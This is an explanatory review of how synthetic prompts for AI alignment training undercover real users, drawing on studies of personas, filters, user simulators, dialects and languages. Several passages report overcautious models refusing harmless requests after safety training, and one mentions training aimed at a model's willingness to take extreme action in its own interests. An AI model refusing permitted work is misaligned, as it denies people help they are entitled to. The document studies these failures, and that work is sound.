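For safety training, developers often begin with a list of harms. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) wanted to preserve a model's safety while training it further on tasks such as mathematics, without access to its original alignment data. They listed 38 keywords, including "self-harm", "weapons" and "privacy violation". For each keyword, they told the model that it had refused a request raising that concern, asked it to repeat the request, and wrote the start of its answer. They made 512 attempts per keyword, which gives 19,456 candidate prompts.

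The developer of one of the models had published its original alignment data, which allowed a direct comparison. On MAUVE, a similarity score from 0 to 1, the method's prompts scored 0.46 against the original data, while three public safety datasets scored between 0.25 and 0.32. This is good evidence that the method recovers some of what the developer used. However, prompts that matched the original data perfectly would also reproduce its coverage errors.

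The method is designed to generate only requests that a model might refuse. Each keyword on the list names something wrong with a request, so none would generate the message from the woman in Cebu, who asked for nothing a model might refuse.

A list can also have several levels. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a model to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Their generator divided politics into subtopics and each subtopic into specific points, then wrote requests in the voices of 38 personas, 28 of them radicals of some kind. They also set target lengths, because the generator otherwise wrote too many short prompts. They abandoned a slot after three failed attempts to fill it.

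Branching spreads prompts well within the branches that exist. But if the generator leaves out a subtopic at the top level, the prompt set loses every point, persona and length under it.

### Personas

One way to expand a prompt set is to vary the person who asks. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, built Persona Hub, a collection of a billion descriptions of people. According to the technology news site The Decoder, they derived some from web texts and generated others from their relationships to existing personas. A generator can then write a prompt from each persona's point of view. Ge and colleagues say the collection can reach "almost every perspective encapsulated within the LLM", but that coverage is still limited to what the model knows. If the model has not learned how people in Cebu mix two languages when they are tired,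 the prompts won't include that mixing, however many personas the generator uses.

In practice, developers use far fewer than the roughly one billion personas in the full Persona Hub collection. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), which compares public persona collections, lists 200,000 in the public release. *Polypersona* (2025), which simulates survey respondents, cut that number to several thousand to reduce computation. Suppose one persona in 100,000 is someone caring for a sick parent in the Visayas region of the Philippines. The full collection would contain about 10,000 of them and the public release about two. A random subset of 5,000 would have about a 5 percent chance of containing any.

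Other collections are built in ways that exclude such people. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, a 2026 project on assistants that offer help unprompted, drew simulated users from a collection based on United States census statistics and left out everyone under 18. *Synthia* (2025) derived personas from posts on the social network Bluesky after removing those not in English.

A persona also specifies only one part of a user's situation. A generator given a perfect description of the woman in Cebu may still write a single tidy message in English about medication. *DeepPersona* describes most synthetic personas as shallow and draws its categories of personal attributes from real ChatGPT conversations.

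### A frame derived from a document

A developer can also derive prompts from a written statement of how the model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set made using the constitution, called "difficult advice", in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude advises them. Typically the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight.

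They divided the constitution into sections, had Claude invent scenarios for each, and had it draft and then revise the prompts. Their appendix gives more detail. They showed Claude the constitution and a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action in its own interests, and asked for a list of relevant principles. For each principle, Claude proposed types of prompt, and for each type, a scenario. From the scenario it wrote a user message and a system prompt, which is the standing instruction a business gives the model. It then sampled a response, reviewed everything, and rewrote the prompt. Finally, it drafted a new response and revised that against the relevant part of the constitution.

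The frame has a clear rationale because each prompt can be traced to a principle. But starting from a worry about extreme action by an AI also narrows the frame. Principles unrelated to that worry are unlikely to make the list, and any that do become dilemmas that the user describes openly, whereas the woman in Cebu describes no dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can enumerate every scenario, and they chose this set because its effects carried over to very different tests.

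Their revision guidance lists the generator's habits. The draft messages opened with "Hi there", introduced the user by name, ran long, and supplied more context than people usually give. Correcting these habits should bring the prompts closer to real ones, but it works only on habits that somebody has noticed, and some of those survive. In one example that the researchers picked at random, a security architect for a power grid explains a problem in four orderly paragraphs.

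Another instruction may remove real situations. If the model refuses to take part in a scenario, the guidance is to treat the refusal as a sign that the scenario is too extreme or unrealistic, and to write a more believable version or make it an explicit role-play. This is sensible when a system prompt tells Claude that it is the president of the United States. But real people's stories sometimes sound invented, and using the model's disbelief as a test of realism will tone those down too.

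### Why a generator favours typical cases

A request such as "write a question a user might ask about medication" has a few very probable continuations and a great many improbable ones. If each call to the generator starts from the same request, without seeing what earlier calls produced, it keeps returning to the probable ones. Kutasov and colleagues therefore suggest generating several documents in one context, where the model can see what it has already written.

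Sampling settings can strengthen the tendency. If two next words have probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, lowering the temperature setting from 1 to 0.6 changes these to 97.5 and 2.5 percent. Another common setting, top-p, keeps the most probable words until their probabilities add up to, say, 95 percent, and gives the rest a probability of zero. If every Cebuano word that could begin a message falls in the remaining 5 percent, no message will begin in Cebuano.

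Training a model to give good responses probably also pushes it to write clear, complete questions, since they look like better work than muddled ones. Models fall back on defaults even when choosing names. When Kutasov and colleagues generated documents about the constitution, they had to forbid the names Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah and Emily.

Measurements support the general pattern. Xu and colleagues note that synthetic data tends to become less diverse as a set grows. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which models trained on generated text produced less varied output. None of this work compares the same model before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, so it doesn't show how much of the narrowing instruction tuning causes.

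Prompt expansion is most likely to leave out rare combinations of features. Suppose 1 percent of a generator's prompts have a long history, 1 percent mix languages, 5 percent include a form-filling tool, and 2 percent mention the important detail only in passing. If these features occur independently, one prompt in ten million has all four. A set of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, even though it contained at least 10,000 examples of each feature.

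Suppose the developer hears about the woman in Cebu, adds her conversation to the seeds, and asks for 1,000 variations. This makes *s* equal to 1. The later numbers are invented, but each loss has an ordinary cause. In 600 variations, the generator mentions the pills first and asks about them, because that is how medication usually comes up in a prompt. A reviewing model then tidies the other 400 and adds a clear question about the pills to half of them, which leaves 200 that preserve her situation.

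### Diversity is different from closeness to real use

Making prompts more diverse is a natural response to this narrowing, but it may not bring them closer to what users write. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues, October 2026) shows why in a study of car searches. It used six language models and nine kinds of prompt to generate 118,098 queries, then compared them with 15,304 real queries from the British marketplace Autotrader. The generated queries were for training a parser, a model that turns a shopper's words into search filters such as make and maximum price. Although they were not alignment prompts, they were generated in much the same way.

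Some prompts told the generator to write with a particular personality, and others told it which sentence form to use, such as a bare noun phrase or a question. The table shows how similar the queries are to one another in meaning (second column, where lower is more varied), how far they are from real traffic (third column, where lower is closer), and how well a parser trained on them performed.

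| Instruction to the generator | Concentration | Distance from real queries | Parser score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3,869 | 902 | 75.98 |
| Personality | 3,789 | 927 | 77.99 |
| Sentence form | 3,691 | 842 | 76.91 |
| Both | 3,653 | 822 | 79.05 |

The plain prompt gave the most concentrated set of the nine. Adding a personality spread the queries out a little and improved the parser, but moved the queries further from real traffic. They were already far longer than what shoppers type, and the personality made them even longer and more often first-person. Instructions about sentence form brought the queries closer to real traffic in all four matched comparisons, but all nine sets were still much more concentrated than the real queries, which scored 2,407.

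The better parser scores don't show which set would serve real shoppers best. Ventirozos and colleagues tested the parsers on recruited annotators' queries, most of which came from scenario cards, and not on live traffic. They also did not control for the extra length of the personality instructions. The closer match also had a drawback, because the clipped sentence forms tended to drop words such as "under" and "within", which removed part of what the shopper wanted.

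Zhu and colleagues found a similar tension between diversity and realism in training data for story completion. They raised diversity by giving the generator more seed topics, and the distance between generated and real stories rose from 2.45 at the lowest level of diversity to 3.02 at the highest. More diversity helped the models they trained up to a point, but a shift away from real data could hurt performance even when diversity was high. A prompt set can therefore have a high diversity score and still have serious undercoverage, because some of its variety may consist of situations that no user brings.

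### What filters discard

Filters exist to remove nonsense and repetition, which are forms of overcoverage. They can also remove unusual prompts that are perfectly good. One common filter uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* words, or word pieces, it is

exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ log *p*ᵢ ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th word after seeing the ones before it. If every word had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20.

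Fang and colleagues measured each prompt's perplexity with a small model and discarded the lowest and highest 5 percent, reasoning that very low perplexity suggests triviality and very high perplexity suggests noise. A small model was probably trained on little Cebuano, so a message that mixes it with English is likely to have high perplexity. Because the cut-off is a percentile, the filter removes the same share of the set however good the prompts are. If mixed-language messages make up 3 percent of the set and all have higher perplexity than the rest, the filter removes all of them.

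They then removed near-duplicates (pairs with a similarity in meaning above 0.85) and prompts whose similarity to the intended harm keyword was below 0.5. Both rules are reasonable for a list of harmful requests, but they work badly for a message that is mostly about a form, because its few important words barely bring its overall meaning closer to any harm.

Suppose 120 of the developer's 200 variations still mix Cebuano and English, and the perplexity filter removes them. The other 80 all involve a form, a father and some pills, so deduplication removes half of them. A relevance filter for medical danger then removes half of the remaining 40 because they read like questions about insurance, leaving 20.

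These filters made little difference to safety in Fang and colleagues' tests. Without them, a Llama 3 model trained on the synthetic data gave harmful responses to 5.91 percent of test prompts, and with all three it did so for 5.99 percent. The figures for OLMo 2, another open model, were 0.55 and 0.57 percent. The differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The test prompts came from four public safety datasets, so the results can't show whether the filters do harm in conversations like the one in Cebu. The results suggest that a developer could loosen such filters without making the model much less safe.

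### Prompts without an acceptable answer

A prompt that passes every filter can still be dropped when the pipeline fails to produce a response worth imitating. An early example is Evol-Instruct, which treated a rewritten prompt as a failure if the reply contained the word "sorry" and ran to fewer than 80 words, since that often meant the model was struggling. The same rule would discard a prompt that got a kind, brief reply beginning "I'm sorry to hear about your father."

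López-Ávila and colleagues measured how many prompts were lost when their model failed to refuse them as instructed. They told the model to refuse each of about 40,000 prompts that it was supposed to refuse, and a second model checked whether it had. They call the prompts with no accepted refusal the drop set. After one attempt, the drop set contained 8,009 prompts (19.88 percent). Retrying the failures, with stronger instructions if necessary, reduced it to 79 (0.20 percent).

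They suggest that the dropped prompts may be the hardest ones, which would make the loss especially bad because the model would train mainly on what it already got right. The figures don't establish that. If every prompt had the same 19.88 percent chance of failing, four independent attempts would leave about 63 failures, close to the 79 they found. Many of the dropped prompts could therefore have failed their first attempt by chance. The stronger instructions complicate the comparison, and the original logs did not record how many prompts each retry recovered. Either way, retrying is an easy way to avoid losing a fifth of the set.

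Fang and colleagues provide better evidence that hard cases matter. When they excluded prompts that had drawn an unsafe response from the model, the trained Llama 3 model gave harmful responses to 4.99 percent of test prompts. When they kept those prompts and replaced the unsafe responses with refusals, the rate was 0.58 percent. For OLMo 2, which was already safer, the choice made almost no difference.

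Replacing failed responses with refusals assumes that refusal is right. One request that Fang and colleagues present as harmful is for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel, which many people would consider legitimate. They measured harmful responses and accuracy on other tasks, but not how often the model refused reasonable requests. López-Ávila and colleagues did, and found that after training only on refusals from the retried set, their model refused 74 percent of the safe prompts in a standard test, up from 2 percent. They had recovered nearly all the harmful prompts, but the training set contained no safe ones.

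Refusing the woman in Cebu would be wrong, and so would giving her an answer that dealt only with box 12. Suppose the check accepts a response only if it also mentions the pills, and the model mentions them one time in ten. About two of the 20 variations that passed the filters would remain, or about seven if the developer allowed four attempts at each. If the developer checked only whether the model had answered the question, all 20 would remain, but around 18 would teach the model to fill in the box and ignore the pills.

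## Which user situations do synthetic prompts miss?

Very little of the evidence on this question comes from the prompts that developers use in alignment training, because developers rarely publish them. Researchers have mostly compared real users with synthetic questions written to test a system, or with user simulators, which are language models told or trained to play the user in a conversation. Similar models write training prompts, often from similar instructions, so training prompts probably share many of the same gaps, but that is an inference.

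Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, came closest to measuring these gaps directly. They used a Llama model to label nearly every example in two open post-training datasets, Tulu 3 (0.94 million examples) and SmolTalk (1.1 million). Tulu 3 mixes real requests, some of them from WildChat, with prompts that GPT-4o wrote in the voices of personas. SmolTalk includes conversations generated with a version of Magpie. Both datasets are meant to train general skills as well as safe behaviour. They did not compare either dataset with the traffic of a deployed model, so their figures show which kinds of requests are rare in the datasets, but not how often users make them.

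### Topics and needs

The clearest case of a missing topic comes from test prompts. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, studied a chatbot at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology that answers students' questions by searching the faculty's web pages and documents. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from those documents. The researchers also asked students what they had recently needed to know, which gave 322 distinct questions from 89 people. They sorted both sets into categories that they had worked out from the students' questions. Four of the categories show how the two sets differed:

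| Category | Students' questions | Synthetic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Class schedule | 27.0% | 8.3% |
| Academic calendar | 7.5% | none |
| Internships | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Thesis procedures | 1.2% | 6.3% |

Only the academic calendar looks like undercoverage in the strict sense, because none of the generator's 1,851 questions were about it. The generator wrote about 150 questions on class schedules, so a larger set would contain more of those. But if it wrote its questions independently, it probably produces calendar questions less than 0.2 percent of the time. The calendar page was the right source for a quarter of the student questions that a single page could answer.

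A bigger gap is questions without a ready answer. Kucia and Gawlik could not match 157 of the students' questions (49 percent) to any single page, because the questions were too vague or depended on personal circumstances or live information. Gemini Notebook worked from the documents, so all its questions had answers there, and a test built from them can't be used to check whether the chatbot admits that it doesn't know. Every calendar question had a matching page, so the two gaps don't overlap. Together they make up about 56 percent of the students' questions.

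Kucia and Gawlik also checked whether the mismatch came from the different sizes of the two sets. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits when two sets have the same mix of categories and 1 bit when they share no categories. The divergence between the synthetic and real questions was 0.203 bits. They then drew 1,000 random subsets of 165 synthetic questions, the same as the number of student questions with a matching page, and compared each subset with the full synthetic set. The divergence was only about 0.016 bits. A subset of that size already covered 93 percent of the categories the generator produced, and additional questions mostly covered more documents within the same categories, so writing more questions in the same way would not have closed the gap.

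The gap led to the wrong choice of search method. The method that did best on synthetic questions put the right page in its top five results 90 percent of the time, but only 53 percent of the time on the students' questions. A faster method scored 55 percent on the students' questions, and a program that always returned the five most requested pages would have scored the same. The size of the gap is uncertain because students filling in a survey may write less than they would to a chatbot, and because the synthetic questions came from one tool with its default settings.

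*Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared the prompts in five safety benchmarks. The study converted each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning and grouped the prompts into six clusters, which GPT-4 named from a few prompts in each. Prompts from the GretelAI benchmark were concentrated on privacy, and those from WildGuardMix on self-harm. A developer who relies on one benchmark may therefore test a model thoroughly for one harm but barely for another.

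This method can show where the five benchmarks differ in coverage, but it can't find a harm that all five leave out, because the clusters come from the benchmarks' own prompts. The number of clusters was also partly a judgment, since one of the two criteria gave five clusters and the other gave six. Bennion and colleagues acknowledge that Western ideas of harm in the benchmarks may have skewed the categories.

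An imbalance in a collection like this can also affect training. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) expanded 2,500 harmful prompts from WildGuardMix into 1.8 million harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages. They note that the scale comes from varying each seed rather than collecting more. The expanded set is therefore likely to lack any harm that the seeds didn't cover.

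*Qwen-Scope* (2026) argues that safety examples built from broad, human-designed categories can miss rarer kinds of unsafe behaviour, so training on them improves refusals mainly in the cases those categories cover. It proposes looking inside the model for safety-related features (patterns of internal activity) that the training examples don't activate.

The open training sets also cover everyday tasks unevenly. Mathematics makes up 36 percent of Tulu, information seeking 25 percent and coding 15 percent. Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice together make up only about 10 percent of Tulu, compared with around 30 percent of SmolTalk. Many requests for advice probably come from people in difficulty. Both datasets include some of these requests, so they differ only in proportion.

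### Ways of writing

The synthetic Warsaw questions were also longer, averaging 15.7 words to the students' 6.8. A student might write "Session end date?", while the generator would produce a full-sentence question about which administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester.

*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) found a similar difference in Danish, using search logs from the Danish National Encyclopedia. Real queries averaged 7 words and were often just a topic, such as the Danish for "human anatomy". Synthetic queries averaged 10 to 20 words. One was a request for a yes-or-no answer, with a brief justification, on whether impressionism differed fundamentally from earlier European painting. Even after a model rewrote the synthetic queries as short keyword phrases, their vocabulary was still richer than that of real queries.

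Synthetic prompts can be easier or harder than real ones, depending on what the system does with them. In the Warsaw study, synthetic questions made every search method look better than it was, but in the Danish study, synthetic queries made the methods that need less computation look worse. Hussain and Nielbo compared an ordinary search with one in which a language model first writes a hypothetical answer and then searches for text like it. The extra step raised the share of queries with at least one result by 32.9 percentage points for synthetic keyword phrases, but by only 14.2 points for real queries. Someone who relied on the synthetic phrases would have added a slow step that most users did not need.

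In the open training sets, the Llama model rated more than 80 percent of user inputs as good or excellent and about 10 percent as poor or very poor, usually because they lacked context or gave unclear instructions. Many real messages have those faults, but nobody has rated a sample of real traffic the same way, so the size of any shortfall in the training sets is unknown. Selecting examples by these ratings can make the shortfall worse. Djuhera and colleagues' first recipe for a smaller dataset kept only examples with inputs rated excellent, so it would drop the message from the woman in Cebu if the model marked it down as unclear. Standard benchmarks consist largely of well-formed questions, so their scores would probably not show the loss.

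Typical prompt length also varies among the safety benchmarks. In three of the five that Bennion and colleagues studied, the median prompt was between 55 and 136 characters long, while in GretelAI and WildGuardMix it was more than 700.

### Conduct over several turns

About 95 percent of Tulu's examples consist of a single request and reply. SmolTalk was designed for conversation, and 70 percent of its examples have more than one turn, but many of these come from a source whose conversations have only three turns. Training on either dataset could expose a model to few conversations as long as the one in Cebu.

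Developers can use user simulators to produce longer conversations. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) built a framework, realsim, to measure how closely simulators resemble people. They selected 1,000 English conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, in 16 areas including health, travel and job applications. A model summarised each user's task in fewer than 20 words, and a simulator then tried to do the same task with a chatbot. The researchers compared real and simulated users on eight dimensions: length, intent, feedback, emotion, personal details, knowledge, complexity of language, and errors.

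The seven simulators tested were UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages from WildChat, and two versions each of three general-purpose models. The "generic" version was told to act as a human user, and the "informed" version had a persona suited to the task. In the last two columns of the table, 0 would mean that a simulator gave the same mix of feedback or personal details as real users.

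| User | Words per conversation | Error rate | Distance in feedback | Distance in personal details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 9.17 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 10.77 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 2.06 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, informed | 524 | 2.95 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 9.91 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, informed | 2,102 | 6.52 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
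| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 2.00 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, informed | 412 | 1.98 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

The six prompted simulators wrote between 2 and 14 times as much as real users. Simulated users also praised the chatbot far more often and tended to volunteer more about their relationships, their past and their plans. Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users are easier to deal with than real ones, so tests that rely on them may give overly optimistic results.

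In all three models, adding a persona made simulated users disclose personal details less realistically. Users with personas explained themselves too much. This may be partly due to the experiment's design, because the task summaries left out personal details and the simulators had to invent them.

Liu and colleagues also report that simulated messages tend to contain fewer grammatical errors. That is true of five of the seven simulators, but UserLM (10.77) and generic GPT-5.2 (9.91) had higher error rates than real users (9.17). UserLM is also an exception on length, partly because its settings capped each message at 25 words. Spelling mistakes are weak evidence that a simulated user is realistic, because generic GPT-5.2 had a similar error rate to real users but wrote more than four times as much and gave noticeably different feedback.

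Some differences appeared only within one area. In conversations about job applications, real users mostly wanted the chatbot to write or revise something, whereas GPT-4o-mini's simulated users asked how to do it themselves. A training set built from those simulations would cover job applications but include too few requests for writing or revision.

For realsim, Liu and colleagues selected stretches of real conversations with at least four turns on one task, and sometimes cut turns that strayed from it. Such a cut could remove the remark about the pills from the Cebu conversation. Their comparison therefore can't show whether simulators ever mention something important in passing.

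*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared user simulators with people on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent uses tools to look up and change bookings and orders. In the study, 451 people played the customers in all 165 tasks, and 31 simulators did the same tasks with the same agent.

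Short turns made up 29.0 percent of the people's turns and 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's. Polite wording appeared in 15.3 percent of the people's turns and 49.0 percent of GPT-4o's. Simulators often opened with a full name, an email address and an order number, where a person might only ask for help with a return. Simulators were also less likely than people to blame the agent when something went wrong. On Zhou and colleagues' 0-to-100 index of resemblance, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. A separate study of 24 simulators also found that they diverge from real users.

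The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 percent. The four simulators that other researchers had trained specifically for user simulation or human-like behaviour produced lower completion rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated role instructions. The simulators' low scores for resemblance to people support that explanation and show that a simulator can make an agent look worse without being more realistic.

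These success rates come from an automatic check of whether the database ended up in the expected state. The human participants judged 70.6 percent of the failures it recorded to be successes, and a third of the successes it recorded to be failures or only partial successes. The comparison between people and simulators is still informative because the same check was used for both, but neither rate is a good measure of how many customers got what they wanted. The participants were also paid to play a role, and a real customer who has lost the price of a flight may be less patient than they were.

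Studies find more consistently that simulated users are too polite than that they write too much. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also used τ-bench and found that real and simulated conversations had similar numbers of turns and words per turn. However, simulated users were polite in 39.2 percent of their turns, compared with 19.9 percent for real users.

### Dialects and languages

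Seshadri and colleagues mainly studied whether simulators represent some groups of people better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and gave each person four of 18 retail tasks. All conversations were in English, with GPT-4o as the agent.

One study compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English in the United States. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with the first group and 39.4 percent with the second. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, though only 22 of the Black speakers were in this age range. Because the groups differed in race as well as dialect, the study can't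 fully separate the effects of the two.

The simulators also predicted the agent's success less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Seshadri and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the gap between the agent's success rates with simulators and with people. This calibration error was 20.3 percentage points for them and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

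Some error of this kind would have appeared with any group. The researchers graded difficulty by running each task five times with a simulator, so a task could be rated hardest partly because of unlucky runs and then seem easier no matter who tried it next. That would raise the calibration error, but it doesn't readily explain why one group's error was so much larger, since both groups drew from the same tasks.

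Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded on 49.2 percent of tasks for American speakers of the standard dialect, 46.2 percent for Indians, 43.7 percent for Nigerians and 43.5 percent for Kenyans. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The calibration error for Indian participants was 18.9 points, the same as for young speakers of African American Vernacular English.

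The evidence on missing languages is more directly about training data. Djuhera and colleagues found that 95 percent of Tulu and 99 percent of SmolTalk are in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, found that English dominated benchmarks, alignment methods and research on attacks, even though the review excluded studies that considered only English.

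A dataset that lists a language may still cover it thinly. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited the Hausa, Swahili and French portions of 20 datasets. Some of these datasets are for training and others for testing, and many consist of labelled social media posts rather than prompts. The audit found no material by native speakers on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. Nearly all the multi-turn conversations in those two languages came from one pipeline that generated and machine-translated them.

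A dataset's size can hide such gaps. One Swahili collection is advertised as having 101,014 labelled items, but its makers built it from three collections that were already in the audit, which in survey terms is overcoverage through duplication. The audit also found that the African languages were better covered in one respect, because four of the Hausa and Swahili portions deliberately include text that mixes the language with English, as the woman in Cebu does, and none of the French portions do. A single annotator made each gap rating, though the team reviewed doubtful cases together.

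Translating English prompts can fill a gap in language coverage but still miss local situations. Neuwinger and colleagues note that a translated prompt usually keeps its English references, so it won't mention a local extremist group or a regional slur. A well-aligned model may also refuse to translate a harmful prompt, which contributes to the shortage.

A language missing from a prompt set does not always lead to unsafe behaviour. Neuwinger and colleagues translated harmful prompts from a standard test into other languages. OLMo 3.1 complied with none of the prompts in English but with 13.7 percent on average across the other languages, while Qwen3.5 complied with less than 1 percent in either case.

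The real conversations available for comparison also have language gaps. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, one of the two sources for realsim. English made up 76.3 percent, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. A synthetic set could match this language mix exactly and still serve speakers of those three languages badly.

### Tool use and other settings

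If the chatbot in Cebu can submit the insurance form itself, a misunderstanding about box 12 may turn into a false claim. There are few published counts of such situations in alignment data, although Anthropic has reported that tool-use data was missing from Claude 4's alignment training. Onuoha and colleagues found one resource on the safety of tool-using agents in the three languages they studied, a set of 156 Swahili tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

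Simulated users in the τ-bench studies can leave out mistakes that real users make. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulators and 45 with people. The user caused the failure in 40.0 percent of the simulated conversations and 62.2 percent of the human ones. People misread their instructions, left out information or were ambiguous, and the agent had to notice this before acting. Simulators followed instructions more precisely, so their failures were more often the agent's fault. An agent that trains only with such simulators gets less practice in catching a customer's mistake before changing an order.

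A common failure was taking the right action with the wrong details, such as returning the wrong item. This happened in 25.2 percent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English, 39.0 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 32.2 percent with simulated users. Because the simulated rate is almost exactly midway between the other two, a developer who compared the simulators with Americans as a whole would have seen a close match, even though the simulators were about 7 points off for each group.

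### Real samples can be narrow too

Synthetic conversations can, however, have more varied users than real ones. For *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model list each user's lasting attributes, such as being a Java developer or preferring bullet points. They then scored how much users differed in the meaning of these attributes, with higher scores for more variety. A uniform sample of WildChat users scored 0.656, while three recent synthetic datasets scored 0.649, 0.689 and 0.706.

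One reason is that many WildChat users are alike. Many talk only about code, and many have used the chatbot too little to reveal much about themselves. Zhang and colleagues filtered the users and deliberately chose 5,000 who differed from one another. This subset scored 0.737, higher than any of the synthetic sets. Because of that selection, the score reflects the range of users in the pool, not the variety in a typical sample.

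This is good evidence against assuming that any random sample of real conversations is more diverse than a synthetic set, but it is weaker evidence about coverage. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of users' attributes, not of their prompts, and the synthetic sets were made for personalisation research, not alignment training. The attributes were also less reliable for real users: annotators found problems with an additional 22 percent of those extracted from real conversations. In one case, the model inferred from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience.

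In Ventirozos and colleagues' car-search study, real queries were more varied than synthetic ones, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' result for a plain WildChat sample. The Warsaw study is closer to Zhang and colleagues' result. Its students' questions drew on only 53 sources, while the synthetic questions drew on 165. That breadth is useful for testing pages that few students need.

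## How do models behave in situations their alignment training missed?

The harm a gap does depends largely on *u*, the rate at which the model fails in conversations its training prompts didn't cover. Experiments can estimate *u* for particular gaps, and they reveal two opposite errors. A model may do something harmful that it would refuse in a familiar setting, or refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one from training.

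The kind of error a model makes in a situation its training missed depends partly on how that situation differs from the training data. Researchers call all such situations "out of distribution". Seth Herd, who spent about two decades in a lab that modelled the brain with neural networks, argues in *Broadening the training set for alignment* that this label is too broad. He compares the training data to an island. Suppose a network learns to recognise forks from photographs. A new fork of an ordinary design is near the shore. If the photographs showed forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is in a lake, with familiar cases on both sides. A six-tined fork is in a bay, because its material and shape are familiar but it has more tines than any fork in the training data. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a transparent table is out at sea.

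Herd also separates differences that should change the model's answer from differences that shouldn't. For a fork, the number of tines matters, but a pattern on the handle does not. In alignment training, the kind of decision the model faces matters, while the length or setting of the conversation often doesn't. A developer can broaden the data along both kinds of difference. There is no standard way to measure how far a situation is from the training data, so placing a finding takes judgment. The message from the woman in Cebu is on a familiar topic but differs from the training prompts in language, history and the way the danger comes up, which puts it some distance outside the range they cover.

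### Harmless neighbours of harmful prompts

On prompts just outside the training set's coverage, models typically err by refusing too much. Safety training often pairs harmful prompts with refusals, but much of the wording in those prompts is harmless. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video includes the phrase "Can you help me" and the making of a video as well as the deceit, and the model learns to associate all three with refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call the harmless parts "refusal triggers" in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

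To isolate the refusal triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o remove only the harm from each training prompt. For example, a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving them legally and securely. The researchers then trained a version of Llama 3 that had rarely refused anything, including only 4 percent of the harmless versions. After training on harmful prompts alone, it refused all the harmless versions. Adding harmless prompts to the training lowered that rate only to 71 percent. The model also refused less often as the rewordings became looser, with rates of 71, 64 and 45 percent for three successively looser sets.

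The obvious remedy is to train on harmless prompts as well, but the choice of prompts matters a lot. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset with 248 harmless prompts made from the triggers.

| Test of the Llama 3 model | Before training | With 22,000 general prompts | With 248 matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless prompts that look harmful | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
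| Refuses harmless general requests | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refuses school mathematics problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Fails to refuse harmful prompts (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched prompts greatly reduced needless refusals but made the model modestly less safe, and it still refused far more than it had before training. Similarity to harmful prompts can't fully explain the needless refusals, because a mathematics problem looks nothing like a request to rob an office. The model may have learned to tell the two datasets apart by style, and so refused anything that didn't read like Alpaca. Matched prompts would remove that shortcut, since they differ from the harmful ones in little except the harm. The refusal rates are approximate because Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

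### Uneven protection of demographic groups

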